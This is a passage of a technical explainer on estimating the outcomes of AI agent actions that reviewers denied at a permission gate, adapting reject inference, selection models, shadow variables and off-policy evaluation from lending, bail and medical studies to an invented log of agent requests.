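2. Give each rejected case a prior, meaning an assumed probability that it is bad. The researchers use the score from the current or a past model.
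3. Draw an outcome for each rejected case at random, according to its prior.
4. Calculate the performance measure as if all the outcomes were real.
5. Repeat with new draws, and average the results until the average settles.

They compared each method's estimate of a model's performance with the model's actual performance on the random loans. The table gives the typical size of the error (the root mean squared error).

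| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in the share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applications | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust estimation | Can't estimate it | 0.117 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Doubly robust estimation, which combines weights with predicted outcomes, did poorly. It had to predict an outcome for every rejected application from thousands of features. It also works loan by loan, so it can't produce an AUC, which depends on how loans rank against each other.

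The researchers also estimated that bias-aware self-learning would raise the return on each dollar lent by up to 2.1 percentage points over ignoring rejected applications, while using Bayesian evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept would raise it by up to 5.7 points. Crook and Banasik's lender likewise had more to gain from a better cut-off than from a better model.

Despite its name, Bayesian evaluation never updates the prior, because there are no outcomes to update it with. Suppose a developer uses it to estimate the harm rate from approving all 1,000 deletions in the invented log. A prior of 5.8% for the denied deletions gives an estimate of 5.8%, a prior of 17.4% gives 11.6%, and a prior of 36.2% gives the correct 21%. The repeated draws can also give a false sense of precision. With the 5.8% prior, 95% of them would fall between about 4.8% and 6.8%, but this range reflects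 only random variation between draws, not the possibility that the prior is wrong.

The method did well on the Monedo loans because its prior was roughly right. Monedo's approval process was fully automated, so the recorded features explained most of its rejections. In the simulation, even badly distorted priors gave better estimates than ignoring the rejected cases. That is encouraging for lenders, whose accepted borrowers make an especially poor test sample, but it may not hold for a log like the invented one, where an ordinary prior gives the same 5.8% as ignoring the denials.

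### Newer methods

Ribeiro and Raimundo's own method, CI-EX, labels rejected applicants even more selectively. In each round, it selects rejected applicants who resemble the accepted good borrowers and, separately, those who resemble the accepted bad ones. It labels only the applicants in each group whose predictions are most confident. The rest may be labeled in later rounds or never.

In tests on LendingClub loans from 2009 to 2012, the model that ignored rejected applicants had the best AUC on accepted loans in most years, though CI-EX came within 1%. CI-EX did best in most years on a measure based on "kickout", which counts how many known bad loans drop out of the accepted group after the correction, relative to good ones. Kickout is practical because it needs no outcomes for rejected applicants, but it doesn't check whether the applicants who replace the dropped ones are any better.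 Label spreading had the worst AUC every year but the best kickout results in the later years, so which method ranks best can depend on the measure.

LendingClub's records also make extrapolation difficult. They have 151 features for accepted loans but only nine for rejected applications, so the researchers filled in the missing features from similar accepted loans. Mansouri found that in 2012, nearly half of all applications had credit scores at which LendingClub issued no loans.

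A more modest approach is to report a range instead of filling in one answer. *The price of a weak shadow variable* does this for the German bank's existing customers. It assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded features, good ones were at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones, and finds every scoring model consistent with that limit. Nine features had seemed statistically significant when the bank looked only at accepted loans. Under the limit, only one of them, membership of the worst credit bureau class, could still be said with 95% confidence to count in the same direction.

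A limit of 1.65 would be too strict for the deletions. The reviewer approved 60% of the harmless ones and 14% of the harmful ones, a ratio of 4.3. Someone who chose 1.65 because it had worked for a bank would get a range that excluded the true value.

### Using reject inference on an agent's log

Approval rates are much higher for agents than for borrowers. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figures, and 97% according to its August figures. In the simulation, bias-aware self-learning helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. Filling in the outcomes of so few denied actions will do little to improve a model's average accuracy.

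However, the missing outcomes can matter even when the approval rate is high. In the invented log, the reviewer approves 93% of requests, and 0.4% of those do harm. If every request ran, 2.2% would do harm, more than five times the rate among approved requests. The same ratio for Monedo's loans was 1.7, even though Monedo turned most people away. If reviewers are good at spotting harmful requests, most of those requests can be among the few they deny. These methods therefore make more sense for kinds of action with many denials, such as deletions, than for the log as a whole.

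Rare harms are a problem for any method that depends on a model's confidence. Monedo had more than 15,000 bad accepted loans to learn from. The invented log has only 38 harmful approved actions, 29 of them deletions. A model trained on these can rank deletions as riskier than routine commands, but so few examples give little basis for using it to select the riskiest 2% of denied actions and label them harmful.

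Actions are also text, and a difference of one character can greatly change what a command does. On a Linux machine, "rm -r ./data" deletes a folder inside the current project, while "rm -r /data", without the full stop, deletes one at the top level of the machine, which other people may be using. A method that assumes similar cases have similar outcomes would treat the second command as safe because the first had a good record. Before using label spreading or a filter for unusual cases, a developer should turn each command into features that matter for harm, such as the full path it affects and whether a backup exists.

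No equivalent of a credit bureau records the outcomes of actions that an agent was denied. The closest substitute is a record of the same action being run on another occasion, for example because another user approved it or because the user who denied it then ran it by hand. Such a record is useful only if the circumstances were similar.

Who made the decisions also matters. If a classifier decides from inputs that the log stores in full, the log resembles Monedo's, and a model's scores may be a reasonable prior for the denied actions that resemble approved ones. If a human reviewer uses knowledge that the log doesn't record, that pushes the correct parcelling factor above 1, as with the deletions. Denials for reasons other than danger can push it below 1. For example, a user who denies a harmless command because they would rather do the job themselves makes the denied group safer.

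When the reviewer is human, a developer should therefore try several factors for each kind of action and see where the decision changes. For the deletions, it changes at a factor of 2.1, and a second reviewer who looks at a sample of the denied deletions can probably say whether they are more than twice as risky as the approved ones. For the installs, this method doesn't work because there is no harm rate among approved actions to multiply.

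Filled-in labels should also stay marked as such in the log. If a developer stores them as ordinary outcomes, the next model will be trained on them as if they had been observed, and its predictions will become labels for the model after that. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that over repeated retraining, reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while sharply reducing the share of bad cases it catches.

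## Correcting for reasons the reviewers saw and the log does not record

Reject inference mostly gave a harm rate near 5.8% for the deletions in the invented log, instead of the true 21%, because the log doesn't record the target that the reviewer could see. Several methods are designed to correct for hidden reasons like this one, but they all need something the log doesn't supply, such as an assumption about how reviewers decide, a second reviewer, or an outside fact.

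### Why reweighting can't fix the deletions

Any weight calculated from recorded features is the same for all 500 approved deletions. If each has weight w, the estimated harm rate is 29w / 500w, which is 5.8% for any w. Extra columns, such as the user or the hour, would change this only if they helped reveal the target.

The right weights depend on the outcome. The 29 approved harmful deletions have to represent all 210 harmful ones, so each should count 7.2 times. The 471 approved harmless deletions have to represent all 790 harmless ones, so each should count 1.7 times. These weights are 1/P(A = 1 | X, Y) instead of the usual 1/P(A = 1 | X), and a developer can't calculate them without knowing how many of the denied deletions were harmful.

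Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, tested ordinary reweighting on 10,459 home loan applications with known repayment results. They simulated ten loan officers whose decisions depended partly on a hidden variable related to repayment, then hid the results of the rejected applications. Models trained with weights based on the recorded features were about as accurate as models trained with no correction.

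### Selection models

The economist James Heckman proposed the best-known correction in a 1979 paper, *Sample selection bias as a specification error*. It uses one equation for the decision and another for the outcome. If S is the amount of damage an action does, they are

A = 1 if γX + u > 0, and otherwise A = 0

S = βX + v

Here γ and β are coefficients to estimate, u is everything unrecorded that inclines the reviewer to approve, and v is everything unrecorded that makes the damage worse. Under the model's assumptions, u and v are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If the reviewer has information about danger that the log lacks and uses it well, ρ is negative, because the unrecorded factors that favor approval also tend to come with less damage.

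Among approved actions, the average damage is then

E[S | X, A = 1] = βX + ρσ × φ(γX) / Φ(γX)

where σ is the standard deviation of v, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The fraction is large when approval was unlikely. An action that the reviewer approved against the odds probably had something unrecorded in its favour, so its good result is a poor guide to similar actions. Heckman's procedure fits the decision equation to all requests, calculates the fraction for each approved action, and adds it as an extra feature when fitting the outcome equation. The coefficient on that feature estimates ρσ.

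For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual version is the bivariate probit. It sets Y = 1 if βX + v > 0, fixes σ at 1, and fits both equations together using

P(A = 1, Y = 1 | X) = Φ₂(γX, βX; ρ)

where Φ₂ is the cumulative probability of two normal variables with correlation ρ.

The reviewer approved 50% of the deletions, and 2.9% of all deletions were both approved and harmful. The model has three unknowns, the approval rate, the harm rate and ρ, and these two figures are not enough to determine all three. Every row below fits the log exactly.

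| Assumed correlation ρ | Implied harm rate for all deletions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% |
| −0.5 | 15% |
| −0.65 | 21% |
| −0.8 | 30% |
| −1 | 52.9% |

In a log with more varied features, the software would return a single answer, but that answer would come from the exact shape of the normal curve. Balachandar and colleagues note that Heckman's model is only weakly identified in this situation, and that versions with yes-or-no outcomes are even harder to fit and may fail to recover the correct values.

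In practice, the model therefore needs a variable that affects approval but not harm. Suppose a reviewer approves 40% of deletions in quiet hours and 60% in busy ones, and the deletions are equally risky at both times. The difference between the harm rates of approved deletions in the two periods then gives an estimate of ρ. If ρ were 0, the rates would be the same. If ρ were −0.65, the rate would be about 4% in quiet hours and 8% in busy ones, because the extra deletions approved in busy hours would be more dangerous.

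This fails if people also do riskier work during busy hours, such as just before a release. It also fails if busy reviewers become careless rather than just more lenient, because ρ then changes between the two periods. The hidden reason is also a yes-or-no fact about the target, which a normal curve only approximates. In the loan studies described earlier, models of this kind helped mainly when people often overrode the lender's scoring model.

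### Shadow variables

A shadow variable, by contrast, predicts the outcome but is independent of the decision once the outcome and the recorded features are known.

Suppose a scanner checks every proposed deletion after the reviewer has decided, and the reviewer never sees the result. It flags 70% of harmful deletions and 20% of harmless ones, whether they target scratch or shared data. The developer can measure both rates on the approved deletions and, if the scanner is a valid shadow variable, apply them to the denied ones. The scanner flags 305 of the 1,000 deletions. If H of them are harmful, then

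0.7 × H + 0.2 × (1,000 − H) = 305

and H is 210, the correct number.

The calculation is sensitive to small errors if the scanner barely predicts harm. Suppose it flags only 30% of harmful deletions and 20% of harmless ones, for 221 deletions in total. With exact rates, the estimate is still 210. But if the developer measures the rate for harmless deletions as 21% instead of 20%, the estimate falls to 122, compared with 194 for the stronger scanner. The rate for harmful deletions is even less certain, because it comes from only 29 cases.

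A 2013 analysis of the German bank's 9,780 applications used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address as the shadow variable. The analysts chose it because it had less effect on acceptance than anything else on the application, but they didn't check whether it predicted default. *The price of a weak shadow variable*, by one of the same analysts, tests this and reports a score of 0.33 on a measure where the usual standard is at least 10. A variable unrelated to default would score about the same.

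The 2013 analysis estimated that a good applicant's odds of acceptance were about 939 times those of a bad applicant with the same recorded features. The new paper's approximate 95% range for that ratio is 1.6 to about 630,000. The bank could therefore have had little unrecorded knowledge of who would default, or have been able to tell almost perfectly. Under the 2013 estimate, the 4,000 accepted applications, including the 169 defaults, are about as informative as 154 equally weighted ones.

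None of the bank's 13 characteristics would have worked. Four had no detectable effect of their own on acceptance, but the best of them scored only 3.0 as a predictor of default. Only the credit bureau score passed the standard for predicting default, at 16.8, but it strongly affected acceptance. In LendingClub's 1.8 million applications from 2014, all six characteristics examined affected acceptance directly.

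The paper proves that we should expect this from a competent lender. A score that predicts default as well as it can from a set of characteristics will use any characteristic that improves the prediction, and any characteristic it uses affects acceptance. A valid shadow variable therefore has to predict default in a way the score can't represent. For example, the risk might be highest at both very low and very high values of a characteristic, while the scorecard can only fit a straight line.

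More data helps slowly when the shadow variable is only weakly correlated with the unexplained part of the outcome. In the paper's simulations, this correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. At 0.5, increasing the number of records from 500 to 8,000 raised the share of trials with a finite confidence range from 53% to 89%. At 0.05, the same increase raised the share from 2% to only 7%.

A strong predictor of harm can be invalid even if the reviewer never saw it. For example, the number of colleagues who opened a directory last month would predict harm from deleting it. But harmless deletions in busy directories more often involve shared data, which the reviewer tends to protect, so the count is related to the decision even after accounting for the outcome. It would be more useful as an ordinary recorded feature, because it partly recovers the missing target.

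### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

When several reviewers handle similar requests, a lenient one produces outcomes for actions that a strict one would have denied. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this to compare a model with human decision-makers without guessing any missing outcomes. The method is called contraction:

1. Take the most lenient reviewer's approved actions, which all have outcomes.
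2. Rank them by the model's prediction of harm, using a model trained on other data.
3. Deny the riskiest until the approval rate falls to that of a stricter reviewer.
4. Count the harms among the actions that remain, and compare them with the stricter reviewer's.

Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 900 of 1,000 requests, and 45 of the approved requests do harm. The model then denies the 100 approved requests it ranks riskiest, including 20 of the harmful ones. That leaves 800 approved requests, including 25 harmful ones. If a stricter reviewer approved 800 of another 1,000 requests and 35 of them did harm, the model did better at the same approval rate.

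The comparison is fair only if requests are assigned to reviewers at random. If the lenient reviewer handles documentation and the strict one handles production databases, the difference between 25 and 35 harms could be due entirely to the kinds of requests they review.

Contraction also can't evaluate approval rates above the lenient reviewer's 90%. It tests a joint rule, in which the lenient reviewer first denies 100 requests and the model then denies 100 more. A model working alone might approve some of the first 100, and nobody knows what those actions would have done. The result therefore supports adding a model to check what a lenient reviewer approves more strongly than it supports replacing the reviewer.

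In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas to bail. They trained a model to predict what defendants would do if released, and used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. In one policy simulation, the model's decisions reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

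Those figures require more assumptions than contraction does. Jailing the same number of people but choosing them differently means releasing some whom judges had jailed, so the simulation relies on estimates of how those people would have behaved. The researchers also point out that judges may care about things the model doesn't predict. The same is true of a reviewer who denies an action because it is outside the task.

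Comparing reviewers can also show whether their hidden reasons are any good. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The reviewer of the deletions has valuable hidden information, but a developer shouldn't assume that every override reflects such information. If overrides are mostly arbitrary, the outcomes are closer to missing at random, and a large correction for hidden knowledge would make the estimates worse.

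It is tempting to go further and use the differences between reviewers to calculate the harm rate for all requests. Chen and colleagues show that random assignment isn't enough for this. Suppose a more lenient colleague reviews another 1,000 deletions with the same mix of targets. The colleague approves all 500 scratch deletions and 400 of the shared ones, and 170 of the 900 do harm. The standard formula divides the difference in harms by the difference in approvals:

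(170 − 29) / (900 − 500) = 35%

The true harm rate across all deletions is 21%. The formula gives the rate among the extra deletions that the colleague approves, most of which are in shared data. The two rates would match if the gap between the reviewers' approval rates were unrelated to hidden danger, but the gap is 10 percentage points for scratch data and 70 for shared data. Even without that condition, the colleague's record limits the true rate to between 17% and 27%, compared with 2.9% to 52.9% using the original reviewer's record alone.

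In their loan simulations, Chen and colleagues trained some models with the formula and others to do as well as possible in the worst case within such a range. The worst-case models performed better, even when the formula's condition held. The researchers suggest this is because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate precisely.

Reviewers can differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of three judges deciding whether people were negligent. The first finds 59% of people liable, including 95% of the negligent and 5% of the careful. The third finds 51% liable, including 55% of the negligent and 45% of the careful. The first judge looks stricter overall but is far more lenient towards careful people. Researchers who treated the gap between 59% and 51% as a difference in strictness could reach the wrong conclusion about how being found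 liable affects people. Similarly, a skilled reviewer may deny more requests than a careless one while approving more of the harmless ones.

### Treating consistent denials as answers

If reviewers almost always deny a kind of action, they may know something worth learning. De-Arteaga and colleagues base a training method on this idea. For the cases their audit flags, which have less than a 5% chance of an observed outcome, they treat the human's prediction as the true outcome and add the cases to the training data. They then reweight the remaining cases in the usual way.

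They tested this on the Allegheny County hotline data, which covers 83,311 reports about 47,305 children. The outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within two years. The added labels did not change overall accuracy, probably because the workers confidently screened out few reports. In the altered data described earlier, the method corrected the model's overestimates for those reports.

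In the invented log, the same method would label all 200 denied installs harmful, and 198 of those labels would be wrong. It would leave the deletions unlabeled, because the reviewer approves half of them. Recording the target wouldn't change this, because the reviewer approves 10% of the shared deletions, which is above the 5% threshold. So the method would label only the requests this reviewer misjudges.

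De-Arteaga and colleagues assume that consistent decisions are correct, and leave shared misconceptions to future work. They also say that their method neither solves nor worsens the problem of reasons the log does not record. The method is safest for actions that a policy forbids. For other actions, we can't tell from the log whether a decision reflects expertise or a reviewer blind spot.

Another option is to ask experts what would have happened in individual cases. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological prognosis, where doctors' decisions can determine which outcomes anyone sees. It evaluates models in the standard way when the outcome is certain and compares their predictions with experts' guesses when it is not. Keeping the two results separate is a good precaution, because a model that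 agrees with the experts may only have learned their mistakes.

### Adding facts from outside the log

A developer who knew that 21% of all deletions, or 210, were harmful could subtract the 29 observed harms and find that 181 of the denied deletions were harmful. Balachandar and colleagues build this kind of knowledge into a statistical model of medical testing. In their model, each patient's risk depends on recorded features and on something unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of a test rises with that risk, but also depends on other factors, such as access to healthcare. They add two constraints to this model.

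The *prevalence constraint* fixes the overall rate of the disease at a figure from public health research. Under the *expertise constraint*, certain features affect testing only by affecting risk. For example, a doctor might consider a patient's height only as far as it changes the chance of cancer. This is close to a shadow variable, but it applies to the patient's risk instead of the outcome.

They applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health study. About half had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among women who weren't tested.

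Without that figure, the model learned that the risk of cancer rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. Younger women rarely have mammograms without a reason, so those who do are at unusually high risk. With the figure, the model learned a more plausible pattern. Among untested women who came to a later visit, 4.1% of those it placed in the highest fifth of risk had a diagnosis in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of those in the lowest fifth.

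The outside figure has to be accurate. Half of the deletions were denied, so their outcomes were never observed, and an error of one percentage point in the overall harm rate shifts the estimate for denied deletions by two points. Cancer researchers can use registries that count cases in whole populations, but there is no equivalent record of what agents' deletions would do. A figure from another company, or from an older version of the agent, could be wrong by far more than a point.

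### What an agent's log allows

Many people review only their own agent, so each request has one possible reviewer. Users differ greatly in leniency, but they also do different work, and contraction across users would not separate the two differences.

A company can create the random assignment that contraction needs. If a team shares a review queue, software can send each request to a randomly chosen colleague. It should randomize by request instead of by session, because a strict reviewer who handled a whole session would see more workarounds in the later requests than a lenient reviewer would.

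An automated gate could choose at random between a lenient and a strict version of its classifier. When the log stores every input to the classifier, there are no hidden reasons to correct for, but the log would still gain the outcomes of actions that the lenient version approves and the strict one would deny. Outages might create roughly random switching without a planned experiment, since Claude Code's classifier switches to a fallback model when the default is unavailable. The log would have to record which model decided, and the developer would have to check that outages don't coincide with unusual work.

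For a single user's log, the number of prompts already answered is a natural variable to use in a selection model, since people deny less as a session goes on. But reviewers also become less accurate as they tire, and the work at the end of a session may differ from the work at the start. Either problem would invalidate the correction.

Scans are more practical, because software can examine the target of a denied deletion without deleting anything. A scan that satisfies the conditions for a shadow variable will be hard to find, but it is much easier to find one that reveals what the reviewer probably noticed, such as whether other people use a directory. A developer can add the result to the log as a new feature. If the scan identified the target reliably, ordinary reweighting would give the correct 21%. The scan has to describe the directory as it was when the agent made the request, so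 it is best run then.

The reviewers approved no installs, so the log can't be used to estimate a scanner's error rates for them. Contraction leaves out whatever every reviewer denies, and a selection model would have to extrapolate from other kinds of action. But if one colleague recognised the package source and approved some of its installs, the log would contain its first install outcomes.

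## Estimating how a new approval rule would perform

Before a new approval rule decides any real requests, a developer can estimate how it would perform by using a log gathered under an old rule. This is called off-policy evaluation. The estimate can be accurate for kinds of action that the old reviewer sometimes approved, but it depends on an assumption for kinds that the reviewer always denied.

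### The value of a rule, including blocked work

The value formula introduced earlier counts a harmless action as worth b when it runs, a harmful one as costing c, and a denied one as worth nothing. But denials have effects too. A wrong denial interrupts someone's work, and a right one may alert the user to a problem. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, therefore give each combination of decision and outcome its own payoff:

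| | Harmless action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Gain g | Lose h |
| Deny | Lose k | Gain s |

Approving a harmless action instead of denying it improves the result by g + k, and approving a harmful one worsens it by h + s. With b = g + k and c = h + s, the earlier formula gives a rule's value compared with denying everything. The value of denying everything can't be determined from the log, but it is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect which rule is better.

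The size of k depends on what the agent does after a denial. Anthropic reports that a wrong block in Claude Code causes a single retry, because the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way. If an agent instead waits overnight for an answer, k could be larger than g. The examples below keep b = 1 and c = 10.

### Weighting the approved actions

Suppose the invented log of 10,000 requests does record the target of each deletion. A new rule would approve routine commands and deletions of scratch data, and deny everything else. The reviewer approved 450 of the 500 scratch deletions, which were worth 441 − 90 = 351. Dividing by the 90% approval rate gives 351 / 0.9 = 390 for all 500. The routine commands are worth 8,701, so the new rule scores 8,701 + 390 = 9,091, compared with 8,882 for the reviewer.

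This is inverse propensity weighting. If R = b(1 − Y) − cY is what an action is worth when it runs, and d(X) is the probability that the new rule approves it, the estimated value per request is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ A × d(X) / e(X) × R

To see why this works, take all requests with features X. The average of A × R / e(X) is

P(A = 1 | X) × E[R | X, A = 1] / e(X)

The propensity cancels, leaving the average worth of approved actions with given features. If outcomes are missing at random, this is also the average worth of all actions with those features. The estimate is therefore unbiased if that assumption holds, the propensities are correct, and e(X) is above zero for every action the new rule might approve.

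### Doubly robust estimation

A developer could instead train a model q̂(X) to predict what an action is worth, and average its predictions over the requests that the new rule would approve. This direct method doesn't need propensities, but any mistake in the model goes straight into the estimate. The doubly robust estimator uses the approved actions to correct the model:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ d(X) × [ q̂(X) + A / ê(X) × (R − q̂(X)) ]

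Here ê(X) is the developer's estimate of the propensity. If q(X) is the true average worth, the average error for an action with features X is

(q̂(X) − q(X)) × (1 − e(X) / ê(X))

The doubly robust estimate is so named because its error is zero if either the model or the propensity is right. A scratch deletion is worth 0.78 on average. If the model predicts 0.50 and the developer puts the propensity at 0.8 instead of the correct 0.9, the direct method gives 0.50, weighting gives 0.88, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.815.

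*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied doubly robust estimation, a method from statistics, to evaluating decision rules. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) analysed how the method performs when neither the model nor the propensities are exactly right.

Doubly robust estimation isn't always the most accurate method. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) tested it on simulated logs of an agent choosing among office tools, where the true values were known. At first, it had the smallest average error in all nine settings, but the direct method's model had counted every call at its listed price, even calls that failed. With a better model of costs, the direct method had the smaller average error in one setting, 0.014 against 0.027. When the test environment differed from the one the model had learned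 from, the doubly robust estimate had a much smaller error, 0.023 against 0.095.

Neither method corrects for unrecorded reasons behind the approvals and denials. At the observed harm rate of 5.8%, approving all 1,000 deletions appears to be worth 362, but the true value is −1,310.

### When the new rule approves what the old one never did

Suppose the new rule also approves the 200 installs from the unfamiliar source. Their true value is 178, which would raise the true total from 9,091 to 9,269. The log contains no approved installs from this source, so weighting adds nothing for them and the estimate stays at 9,091. The estimate would be the same if all 200 packages were malicious, although the true total would then be 7,091.

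*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that weighting is wrong by exactly the expected value of these unsupported actions. In effect, weighting gives each of them a value of zero. The value formula also gives a denial zero, so these actions are scored as if they had been denied. But if the developer uses the same method to count harms, it treats all 200 installs as harmless.

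In the doubly robust estimator, A is 0 for every install, so the correction never applies and the estimate is just the model's prediction. The regression described earlier gives installs the same risk as routine commands, so the 200 installs get an estimated value of about 198 regardless of what they contain.

Sachdeva and colleagues also give a simple test for the problem. For each request, the test divides the new rule's probability of making the logged decision by the old reviewer's probability of making it. With full support, these ratios should average close to 1. For the rule that approves the installs, the average is 0.98, and the missing 0.02 is the installs' share of all requests.

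They compare several remedies:

- The developer can forbid the new rule to do anything the old one never did. At an approval gate, this means continuing to deny the installs.
- The developer can extrapolate, either with a model's prediction or by assigning the worst possible value to unsupported actions.
- The developer can limit how often the new rule takes unsupported actions. With a limit of 1% of requests, it could approve half of the installs.

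In tests on image classification and credit-card data, the outright ban did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. The limit and the doubly robust method did well, but the doubly robust method got worse as its model had fewer features to learn from. A limit is less reassuring at an approval gate, because it restricts the error in the average value, and one malicious package can still do a great deal of damage.

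*DOLCE* (2025) points out that replacing the rule under study with one the data can support changes the question being answered. For example, a developer who wants to know whether to approve installs can't find out by evaluating a rule that denies them.

Another option is to report only what the log supports. Li marks a rule's value as "not identified" when it depends on actions with no data, and shows that the difference between two rules may still be known. Suppose two rules approve routine commands, scratch deletions and installs, but one also approves deletions of shared data. The reviewer approved 50 of the 500 shared-data deletions, and those 50 were worth −170 in total, so all 500 are worth −1,700. The rule that approves shared-data deletions is therefore 1,700 worse, whatever the installs are worth.

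The difference in performance between the old and new rules is identifiable only if they agree on every action that has no data. Li therefore tested a fallback that keeps the old rule's decision wherever the two disagree and there is no data. The fallback made the difference identifiable in all five runs where some actions had no data. However, a conservative confidence interval never showed that a new rule was better, in these runs or in ten others on the same public data.

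### Worst-case bounds

A developer who has to say something about the missing part can give a range. For the deletions, when the log doesn't record their targets, the overall harm rate is

P(Y = 1) = P(A = 1) × P(Y = 1 | A = 1) + P(A = 0) × P(Y = 1 | A = 0)

The log gives every term except the last, the harm rate among denied deletions, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall harm rate is therefore at least 0.5 × 5.8% = 2.9% and at most 2.9% + 50% = 52.9%. The true rate, 21%, is within this range. The width of the range equals the share of deletions that the reviewer denied.

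Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) apply the same reasoning to a rule's value in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They estimate the part of the value that the log supports in the usual way and put bounds only on the rest. The 200 installs are worth between −2,000 and 200, so the rule that approves them along with routine commands and scratch deletions is worth between 7,091 and 9,291. The reviewer's value of 8,882 falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the log whether the rule or the reviewer is better.

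*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) argues that a range is the correct answer when support is missing, and that people who take the range as a sign of a weak method misjudge what they can learn from the data. Estimating a single figure would require an assumption, such as the prior in Bayesian evaluation. Contraction avoids such assumptions, but only for rules at least as strict as the most lenient reviewer.

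### Limiting how much riskier denied actions are

Rambachan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the harm rate among denied cases is within certain multiples of the rate among approved cases with the same features. If the denied deletions are at most Γ times as risky as the approved ones, the overall harm rate for deletions is at most 2.9% × (1 + Γ).

| Assumption about the denied deletions | Harm rate for all 1,000 deletions |
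|---|---|
| None | 2.9% to 52.9% |
| At least as risky as approved ones | 5.8% to 52.9% |
| 1 to 3 times as risky | 5.8% to 11.6% |
| 1 to 8 times as risky | 5.8% to 26.1% |
| 3 to 8 times as risky | 11.6% to 26.1% |
| Odds of harm within a factor of 10, either way | 3.2% to 22.0% |

The denied deletions are actually 6.2 times as risky, so the range that assumes 1 to 3 times excludes the true value. A range can be narrow just because someone made a strong assumption. The range that assumes 3 to 8 times includes the true value and is enough to make the decision, since all of it is above the 9.1% cut-off.

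The last row uses Mansouri's version of the limit, which applies to odds instead of rates. The odds of harm are 9.2 times as high for a denied deletion as for an approved one, so a limit of 8 would exclude the truth if it applied to odds, but include it if it applied to rates. Anyone borrowing a limit from another study should check whether it applies to odds or rates.

Rambachan and colleagues put the limit on outcomes because it is hard to judge how strongly unrecorded facts influenced a person's decisions. They also suggest reporting the point at which a conclusion changes. In their study of personal loan applications to a large Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how much applicants without loans would have to differ from those with loans for that gap to disappear, so that readers could judge whether such a difference was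 plausible.

A developer can sometimes show from the log that a new rule is better than the existing one without assuming any limit on the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows how to check this when harmful approvals and harmless denials count as equally bad errors. The developer assumes that the existing rule was right about every action with a missing outcome, which is the hardest case for the new rule. If the new rule still makes fewer errors, it is better whatever those outcomes were.

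A rule that approves scratch deletions makes fewer errors than one that denies every deletion, whatever the missing outcomes are. Denying scratch deletions is wrong for the 441 that ran and did no harm. Approving them is wrong for the 9 that did harm, plus at most the 50 that were denied and so have no recorded outcome. If a harmful approval counts as 10 errors, the lenient rule could do worse, because its worst-case score relative to denying them is 441 − 590 = −149. But for denying them to score higher, at least 37 of the 50 denied scratch deletions (74%) would have had to be harmful, compared with only 2% of the approved ones.

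For kinds of action with no approvals, such as the installs, Khan and colleagues suggest assuming that the average outcome changes only gradually between similar cases. If the harm rate can change by at most L per unit of distance, and an approved kind of action at distance D has harm rate m, then the harm rate for the kind with no approvals is between m − LD and m + LD. Suppose a developer assumes that the harm rates for installs and routine commands differ by at most 5 percentage points. The harm rate for installs is then between 0% and 5.1%, and approving all 200 is worth between 88 and 200. That would justify approving them, but only because the developer assumed that installs resemble routine commands. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) uses a similar assumption and reports a range both where data is sparse and where it is missing.

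Bounds can also guide the choice of a rule. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, 2021) deals with bail recommendations from a fixed formula, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs, as an automated gate often does. The method picks a conservative rule and limits the probability that the new rule will do worse than the old one.

### A denial changes what the agent does next

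All these estimates treat each request separately, but an agent usually reacts to a denial. Suppose that after every denied install, the agent asks to delete the old package and rebuild it, and that these deletions resemble the others in the log. The reviewer approves half of them, and 5.8% of the approved deletions do harm, so a denied install leads to harm 2.9% of the time. Running the install would have done harm only 1% of the time. Evaluating each action separately would count the denial as preventing that 1%.

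Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions shows the same gap. The automated reviewer denied 7 of the 720 it checked. In 4 of those cases the agent continued by a safer route, and in 3 it stopped to ask the user. The 4 safer routes had their own outcomes and the 3 questions took up the user's time, so a simple evaluation that scored all 7 denials as zero would miss these effects. A new rule that denied different actions would lead to different replacements, which the old log doesn't record.

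For this reason, Li warns against copying a session's final result onto each of its steps. In principle, a developer could weight whole sessions by multiplying the weights of all their decisions, but the product quickly gets too large to be useful. If a session has 20 decisions and the old gate made each one with probability 0.5, the session's weight is about a million.

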